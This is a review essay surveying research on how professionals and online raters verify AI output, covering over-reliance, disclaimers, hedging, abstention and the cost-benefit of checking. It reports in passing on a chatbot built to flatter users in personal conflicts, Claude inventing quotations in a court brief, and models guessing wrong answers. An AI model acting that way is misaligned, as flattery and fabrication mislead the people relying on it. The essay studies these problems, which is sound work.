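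Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave online raters a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. Some raters saw the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI split the question into parts, and the raters answered the parts on which it had low confidence. The figures below cover 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence.

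| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Jain and colleagues** | | |
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposed verdicts, each with a full argument | No significant change | No significant change |
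| **Xu and colleagues** | | |
| No AI help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

In Jain's experiment, the full output was the most helpful when the AI was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped less but avoided the harm, presumably because raters had to draw their own conclusion from the quotations. Evidence alone was also the only version that significantly improved accuracy overall. The two opposed verdicts made no detectable difference, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored them.

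In Xu's study, showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right. When its first suggestion was wrong, 61.0% of participants adopted one of the two suggestions. They were correct 22.0% of the time, because the second suggestion was sometimes right, while those who rejected both were correct 28.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people who saw the suggestions did no worse on these questions than people who didn't, so many would probably have got them wrong anyway. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct.

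Splitting the task raised accuracy on long reading passages from 37.5% to 62.5% but lowered it by 41.7 points on the science questions, though both figures rest on few questions. It did not help people detect deception. In one kind of failure, the AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about the gardening advice, and none of them covered whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. A checklist written by an AI can draw a reviewer's attention away from the main problem in the same way.

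Xu and colleagues argue that splitting the task caused less over-reliance because participants did not see the AI's answers directly. But they describe a screen that showed the AI's answer to each part, so this explanation is doubtful.

An aid that doesn't recommend a decision can make people too sceptical. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers against a document. People given an LLM's explanation and recommended decision missed more of the AI's errors, while those given an aid with no recommendation tended to reject correct answers.

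### When a verdict helps

A verdict can be useful when the AI is accurate and people can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a lawsuit. The students checked whether each debt case met seven legal requirements. Half also saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with quotations they could view in the original court papers.

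The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They accepted some wrong verdicts that students working alone would have rejected, but caught most of the AI's mistakes. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on whether the papers supported the amount of the debt.

The AI was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, so the tendency to follow it did much less harm than it did with Jain's hardest sentences. The legal questions were also easier to verify. A student can check in the file that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, while a rater judging a sentence about the wider world may need to weigh several websites.

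The best display may also change as users gain experience. With practice, the unaided accuracy of Jain's raters on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, evidence alone no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate on the hard sentences. Experts may resemble the practised raters more than the beginners, so a display that helps trainees could make senior colleagues less accurate. A tool could let experienced users hide the verdict until they have reached their own.

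### Calling the AI a tool, an employee or a colleague

Changing the stated source of advice seems to affect what professionals think of it more than what they do with it. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, labelling advice as AI lowered radiologists' opinion of it but not their diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy varied much more between individual physicians than between labels. Two of the eight pieces of advice each physician received were wrong. About 28% of the 138 radiologists rejected both, and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times.

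Ratings of advice are also inconsistent. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians rated it higher when they thought an AI had given it.

Some companies now present AI agents as staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their employer lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, and told others that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 or from Alex, a recent hire.

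Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers scored managers' accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors they found with the share of their flags that were correct. Managers averaged 0.48 under the AI tool label, and the average differed by less than 0.01 under the other two labels. This is one of the most direct comparisons between checking an AI's work and a junior colleague's, and managers showed no sign of being more lenient with the AI tool.

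Among managers whose employers already list AI agents on their charts, however, changing the label from AI tool to AI employee lowered the accuracy score by 0.07, from 0.44, or about 16%. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. One manager, interviewed about who is at fault when an AI makes a mistake, said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

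This finding should be replicated before companies rely on it. The subgroup contained about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label, if its share was the same in the experiment as in the survey. The experiment also varied more than the label, because finance managers read that they had recently started using the AI tool but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. That might have made ALEX-3 seem more dependable. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published by BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't say that the drop was confined to this subgroup.

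Treating an AI as a colleague can also make people more cautious. Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) said this made it unclear who was responsible for an error, and some delayed or avoided using a capable system for that reason. They were more comfortable with an AI teammate for brainstorming, where nobody would use the output without further work.

Putting an employer's or specialist vendor's brand on an AI might have a similar effect to giving it a place on the organisational chart, because both imply that somebody has already vetted it. Wiles and colleagues varied the AI's role but not its brand, so their results support this only indirectly.

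### Drafts, defaults and requests for a second review

A pre-filled draft makes accepting an AI's work easier than replacing it. The studies of patient messages and visit notes do not show how much this contributes to missed errors, because every physician had a draft ready to approve. Requiring physicians to choose a diagnosis before the "send" button becomes active would make them do some of the thinking that the draft otherwise replaces.

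A tool's default for unanswered questions can also matter. In Worledge's experiment, students had 10 minutes per case, and the website marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied. Running out of time therefore counted in favour of the company suing, though the experiment did not test the effect of this default. Reviewers at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case. Marking unanswered requirements as "not reviewed" would show the judge which ones nobody had checked.

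The cost of asking for help also affects how often people ask. Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. When this was free, 98% of those in the AI-tool group said yes. In another version, managers earned money for asking if they had found less than half of the errors, but paid a penalty for asking if they had found most of them. Only 45% asked in that version. A free request button could therefore send senior staff too many documents without showing them which ones need attention. A small cost would make requests more selective, but only managers who know how much they have missed can choose well.

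### Keeping the AI's finding on file

A radiologist who overrules an AI may worry about looking negligent if the AI turns out to be right. That worry should be greater when the AI's finding stays in the patient's record. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 by telling radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would be saved and in others that they would be deleted. Wrong AI results misled the radiologists in both cases, but somewhat less when the radiologists expected the results to be deleted.

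Patients' reactions could add to the pressure. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* reports an online experiment in which participants received lung scan results and chose between another scan in six months and immediate further testing. When the radiologist was less concerned than the AI, 47.9% followed the radiologist's recommendation, compared with about 63% when there was no AI or the two agreed, and 64.5% when the radiologist was more concerned.

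Radiologists therefore risk losing patients' confidence if they dismiss an AI's alarm, but not if they raise a concern that the AI did not. If patients can see the AI's finding, this gives radiologists a reason to go along with false alarms, which could lead to unnecessary tests, but no similar reason to go along with the AI when it misses a cancer.

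## Do disclaimers and warnings make people check?

A general notice that an AI can make mistakes seems to have little effect on how people use its answers. Messages about a particular answer or type of task can have more effect, though in one experiment they led people to check less. Researchers have tested hardly any of these messages on practising professionals. Most participants in the studies below were online workers, and the main test of the standard ChatGPT notice used medical students.

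The table lists four kinds of message and what each changed in these studies.

| Message | Opinion of the AI | Checking | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice ("can make mistakes") | Little or no change | Not recorded | Little or no change in most tests |
| Warning about a named failure | Slightly lower trust | Not recorded | Little change from a banner, some improvement from notes on the affected items |
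| Hedge or uncertainty score inside an answer | Lower confidence in one experiment, no change in another | More in one experiment, less in another | Higher accuracy in one experiment, no change in another |
| Declining to answer | No clear change | Not recorded | People who rate themselves expert accept more of the later advice |

### General notices

ChatGPT's standard notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their answer. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

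This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The students seldom followed the AI anyway, so there was little reliance for the notice to reduce. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the notice could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of switching. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the advice was never plainly wrong and the trial could not measure over-reliance. The notice may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

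*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other remedies. Its 400 online participants answered hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and a third saw an argument that never stated its answer. The results below are for reasoning questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

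| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and unstated answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but they may have made people follow right advice less often as well. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), and it did not do so on the jar task. Because the researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, people reminded to verify the advice could only think about it again. The experiment therefore measured how cautious people were rather than whether they checked.

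After reviewing these two studies and others, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies for organisations to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they describe, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation.

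### Why people stop noticing a notice

A notice that appears with every answer cannot help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose 5% of an AI's answers are wrong and a doctor checks every answer because of the notice. She will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and may reasonably start to ignore the notice. When people respond less to a signal because it is repeated, psychologists call it habituation, and hospital staff call it alarm fatigue.

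Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best on new or occasional users, because frequent users get used to them. They suggest varying the wording or showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. Their participants answered only four questions, too few to get used to the disclaimer. A lawyer who has seen the same notice every working day for a year will probably respond to it less than those participants did. None of the experiments in this section followed people for that long.

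### Do readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty?

A disclaimer could also backfire by making an AI seem candid. Todkar (2026) raises this possibility in *The Transparency Trap*, after a survey in which 52 people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer.

The evidence that the disclaimer affected trust is thin. It comes from written comments, such as one respondent's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The paper does not compare trust ratings with and without a disclaimer, the obvious test. The disclaimer on the AI passages also described them as information "about AI systems", so readers may not have thought that an AI had written them.

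The survey's main measure is also doubtful, because respondents evidently could not report accurately how much the disclaimer had influenced them. They rated its influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, depending on its position and type. Todkar also sees signs of habituation in the AI passages, where a banner at the top scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, but a difference that small is not evidence of habituation.

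The idea is plausible, since some people in the earlier experiment on sources found an answer more credible just because it had links. To test it, researchers would need to add a disclaimer at random to right and wrong answers and record which answers people accept.

### Warnings about a particular failure

A warning can instead describe how the AI tends to fail. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly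 change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

A small effect on people's judgement remains possible. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and their confidence intervals for the explicit warnings extend to a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right. The result also may not carry over to factual work, because these users had no easy way to check who was at fault in a quarrel, while a lawyer warned about invented quotations can search for them.

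In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) attached warnings to items where the AI performed poorly. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, and a second had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI, plus a note on 10 of the 30 items giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item, such as 20% for two similar woodpeckers.

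The notes clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People with the AI alone identified these birds less accurately than people with no AI, and the notes removed that harm. The notes made no significant difference on the other types of item that had them. Overall accuracy with the notes was significantly higher than without AI in two of the three tasks, but never significantly higher than with the AI alone. Blanchard and colleagues say the notes improved verification and reliance across all three tasks, which overstates these results. However, each group had only about 25 people per task, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

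The traffic light in Qazi and Ali's follow-up trial was also a warning about particular cases, and it improved physicians' scores. That trial comes closest of this research to testing a warning on professionals at work, but the improvement may not have come from checking.

### Hedged answers

An AI can express doubt within the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the workers had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some, it began half of its answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

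| | Same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy almost to that of people working without it. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

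The hedges led to some extra checking. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. But they were not significantly more likely to click the AI's links for hedged answers, and overall use of sources did not differ significantly between the groups that had the AI.

People may also overreport how often they check. Participants clicked a link on about a third of questions, but on about two thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the link titles. The surveys of programmers and hospital staff may overstate checking for similar reasons.

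A newer experiment recorded clicks and searches and found that more detailed information about uncertainty can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates without medical jobs a similar set of questions. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

People who saw scores for each step clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They seem to have used the scores in place of outside sources, although the scores came from the same model as the answer. Scores for each word instead raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the scores significantly changed accuracy.

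The step scores may still have helped people choose what to check. People who saw them searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), while the group without scores showed no significant difference. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that one reason accuracy did not improve is that LLMs are often overconfident when they are wrong.

Hedges are most useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20. If the AI hedges 20 answers at random and the reviewer checks those, the reviewer will cover about two of the errors. If it hedges eight of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, checking the hedged answers will cover eight.

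Current AI hedging appears closer to random than to a reliable sign of uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that LLMs hedge often but that their hedges do not reliably track the model's certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites other work in which models favoured decisive answers and hedged little. The two accounts differ on how common hedges are, but under either, an unhedged answer is weak evidence that the AI is right.

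Accurate information about how uncertain an AI output is helps only if people use it. According to *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), clinicians may ignore such information when it is too complex or fits badly into their work, and treat the output as either correct or incorrect.

### When the AI declines to answer

When an AI declines to answer, the user has no wrong answer to accept, but declining can also change how people treat the answers it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 online participants making eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group learned beforehand that the AI advised selectively, and on two randomly chosen decisions it showed "No advice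 available". The table gives the share of people who switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts and the other participants responded differently (p = 0.016), though the fall among the others could be due to chance. Among self-rated experts, seeing the AI decline to give advice seems mainly to have prevented a loss of interest. When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Acceptance did not fall among those who had seen the AI decline.

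Expertise here means confidence in one's own financial skills. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the experts accepted more advice because they had less of it to weigh up, but they estimate that this reduced effort raised acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 15-point gap in the table.

The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment did not test whether an AI that sometimes declines to answer helps people catch errors. When an AI is sometimes wrong, the same willingness to accept advice could lead people to miss more errors, especially if they assume that it answers only when it is sure.

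In a survey on AI prescribing, *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) found that clinicians' preferences depended on why the AI was uncertain. When the case itself was ambiguous, 71.0% preferred a summary of the competing options and 15.3% preferred the AI to abstain. When the AI lacked knowledge, 46.9% preferred abstention and 36.9% preferred the summary. The survey measured stated preferences, and clinicians might behave differently with a patient waiting.

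Medical models have also been poor at declining to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a model declined in only about 13% of the cases where human annotators thought it should. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models with differently worded options to decline. On average, they chose the option most often when it meant rejecting the available answers, less often when it meant admitting they didn't know, and least often when it meant asking for help.

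### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to add disclaimers to medical answers more often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 patient questions, asking each question three times. It counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

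| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any notice on a chatbot's web page. The table therefore shows a decline in one kind of statement within answers, and people using a chatbot may have seen other warnings.

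Sharma and colleagues report that the share of medical images for which models gave disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. Disclaimers on images became rarer in most models, but the 2025 rate was probably higher than 1.05%.

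The researchers ran these tests between February and April 2025, and it is unclear whether disclaimers have become more common since. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have meanwhile launched consumer health services, according to Digital Watch's *Yale expert warns against overtrusting AI health chatbots*.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. General notices have had little effect in experiments, so restoring a standard disclaimer would probably not lead many people to check. It would help doctors even less, because they already know that a chatbot has no medical licence and need to know which part of the answer may be wrong.

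### Notices and liability

Companies may also display a notice to limit their liability if someone relies on a wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

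A notice can also weaken a professional's excuses. In 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz claimed he had not known that the AI could invent a case. A lawyer whose AI tool displayed the words "Check important info" would struggle to claim the same.

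## When is skipping the check a reasonable decision?

Skipping a check is reasonable when the time it would take is likely to do more good elsewhere than the check would do by preventing errors. Some experts who accept AI work unchecked may be judging this correctly, since a lawyer or doctor who checked everything would have less time for other clients and patients. But to judge it well, they need to know how often the AI is wrong on that kind of task and how good they are at finding its errors. They learn little about either from ordinary experience.

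### What a check is worth

A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI drafts a contract clause that has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, and the error would cost $5,000 to fix later. A lawyer can check the clause in ten minutes, for $50 of working time, and would find 70% of such errors. The check saves $70 on average (0.02 × 0.7 × $5,000), which is more than it costs, so the lawyer should do it. If a better AI reduced the chance of an error to 1%, the check would save only $35 on average, and the lawyer should skip it. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.4%.

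The answer changes if somebody else bears most of the loss. If the lawyer would pay only $1,000 and the client would pay the rest, the check is worth $14 to the lawyer but takes $50 of work, so the lawyer does better by skipping it, even at an error rate of 2%. The client would still want the check, because it saves the two of them $70 in total.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that workers can choose to skip the check without any bias or misplaced trust. In its model, workers decide whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result, and a failure may harm them less than it harms their employer. Workers who are poor at finding errors may do best for themselves by delegating and not checking, which can leave the employer with worse results than before it had AI. A small difference in checking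 ability can determine whether a worker checks. The model doesn't show how often workers skip the check for these reasons.

Employers could pay people for accurate work, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that this gets more expensive as AI improves, because a check changes the result only when the AI has made an error. In the contract example, checking raises the chance of a correct clause by 1.4 percentage points, so a bonus for correct work would have to be more than about $3,570 to cover a $50 check. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to be more than about $35,700.

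Some checks are worth doing on almost any assumptions. When Paul Wilkins refiled the Louisiana brief, he knew that Claude had invented quotations in the first draft. If he had put the chance of another invented quotation at only 20%, and a search of the cited cases would have found it 90% of the time, avoiding the $1,000 sanction would have justified $180 of work, or 36 minutes at $300 an hour. Professional duties can also require a check whatever the calculation shows, as the ruling in *Farris* does for citations in court filings.

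### How long to spend on a check

The formula treats checking as a yes-or-no choice, but people can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. In one example, a reviewer takes an average of five minutes to find an error, ten more to fix it, and ten hours to deal with the consequences if it gets through. By Lijo's formula, the reviewer should skip the check if the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, spend about 4 minutes on it at 2%, and about 12 minutes at 10%.

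A reviewer who follows this rule lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI's error rate is 2% or 10%. Above the threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer then checks less.

In this model, trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but the extra errors take up so much time later that the overall loss is about 34 minutes. A reviewer who assumes that every draft contains an error loses only about 7 minutes.

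Lijo applies similar reasoning to the task that GPT-4 handled badly in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. Consultants given GPT-4 without training finished about 7 minutes sooner than those without AI, but were wrong 14 percentage points more often. The time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 49 minutes, which seems unlikely once a client has acted on the advice.

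### What a clean record can show

An expert who stops checking after finding no errors in 30 AI drafts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 9.5%. If 9.5% of the AI's drafts contained errors, it would still produce 30 correct drafts in a row about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The expert can rule out even less if the checks missed some errors.

| Checks in a row that found nothing | Highest error rate not ruled out, if checks find every error | If checks find 70% of errors |
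|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The lawyer in the contract example should check the AI's work if its error rate is above 1.4%, and would need about 300 checks without finding an error to be this confident that the rate is low enough to skip checking.

That is a stricter standard than a sensible decision requires. The check costs 1% of the loss it might prevent, so it is worth doing if the chance of finding an error is above 1%. A lawyer who starts with no idea of that chance, and so treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, should estimate it at 3.1% after 30 clean checks and below 1% after 99. A lawyer with good reason to expect few errors, such as colleagues' records on the same kind of clause, could stop checking sooner.

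When users judge an AI's reliability from experience, they leave out the errors they missed in unchecked work. A lawyer who checks 30 drafts and then uses 270 more without checking may remember 300 drafts without a problem, but only the 30 checked drafts are good evidence. An error in one of the others may not be discovered until the parties to the contract have a dispute years later. Checking a random tenth of the drafts would add to the evidence and take about a tenth of the time needed to check them all.

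A long enough record of error-free work can justify skipping the check. In an experiment by Lijo, the model Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 short briefs from company accounts without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs Lijo assumed, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so a reviewer could reasonably have skipped it.

In the same experiment, Lijo put errors into 30% of a set of drafts and had another AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review them. The reviewer corrected every error when Lijo told it the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the reviewer was an AI following instructions about costs, but a professional who believes a false error rate has the same reason to check less.

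### Does a good record carry over to other tasks and models?

A lawyer who has found an AI's summaries accurate has learned little about whether its citations are accurate, and experience with one model may not apply to another. Models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

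The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

These figures measure how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer. Neither its guessing rate nor its overall error rate is the *p* in the formula, because a professional's ordinary tasks may be easier or harder than these questions. But a high guessing rate does mean that the user will get less warning when the model doesn't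 know the answer.

A record can also go out of date when a company releases a new version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. New versions can get worse at particular tasks, too. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index but scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one coding test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who had stopped looking for omissions because the older version made few would have had no warning of the change.

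### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The contract example assumed that *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, stays at 70%. In practice, *d* probably falls as errors become rarer. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was sometimes present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when the target was present half the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

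Experts too may miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the daily work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12% of the same cancers. They knew that session was part of a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

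Older vigilance research, in which people watched displays for occasional signals, also found that people missed a larger share of the signals when they were rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A draft contract also stays in view, but a reviewer's attention can still drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most missed rare targets to such drift, based on an experiment with 60 people.

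People also become less willing to report what they see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying one was present, but they were not consistently worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. A lawyer who has read 200 clean drafts may therefore notice an odd phrase in the next one and decide it is probably fine.

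The size of this effect in professional checking is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the average reported effect is too high. The effect was also larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, which reviewers of AI work seldom do. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets, so some reviewers might start flagging harmless wording. All of this research concerns images and signals rather than text. Rarity should matter less for a mechanical check, such as searching a judgment for each quotation, because the lawyer does not have to notice anything odd.

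If *d* falls along with *p*, checking a better AI is worth less both because there are fewer errors and because the checker finds a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate in the contract example halves to 1% and the lawyer, now expecting fewer errors, finds only 50% of them instead of 70%. The check is then worth $25, rather than the $35 it would be worth if the lawyer still found 70%. Although the AI makes half as many errors, the share of clauses with an error that the lawyer misses falls only from 0.6% to 0.5%. To keep finding 70%, the lawyer would have to check more carefully, which is why *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying a highly accurate AI can take more work rather than less.

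### When checking costs as much as doing the work

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) gives a different reason why AI may save lawyers little time: checking its output uses up the time it saves. In an article for the University of Auckland, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj presents this as the hypothesis that any gain in efficiency will bring a matching increase in verification work, so AI will often have negligible value to lawyers.

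The argument is strongest for legal research, where a lawyer may have to read a case in full to confirm what an AI wrote about it, and weaker for legal work in general. A critique in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on parts of a file. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. AI also saved time for the law students who checked default judgments, though that was a narrow task with the evidence already in the file.

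Checking usually seems to take much less time than doing the work, but it still limits how much faster AI can make experts, according to figures Lijo takes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Even an instant and flawless AI would make them at most 3.7 times as fast if they reviewed everything. With GPT-5, a model from 2025, they would be only 1.12 times as fast if they had to redo every draft that was not better than their own work. The review times come from experts grading the drafts, which may take more or less time than checking them for use. The effort of checking also varies by field, and many developers in Sonar's survey said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

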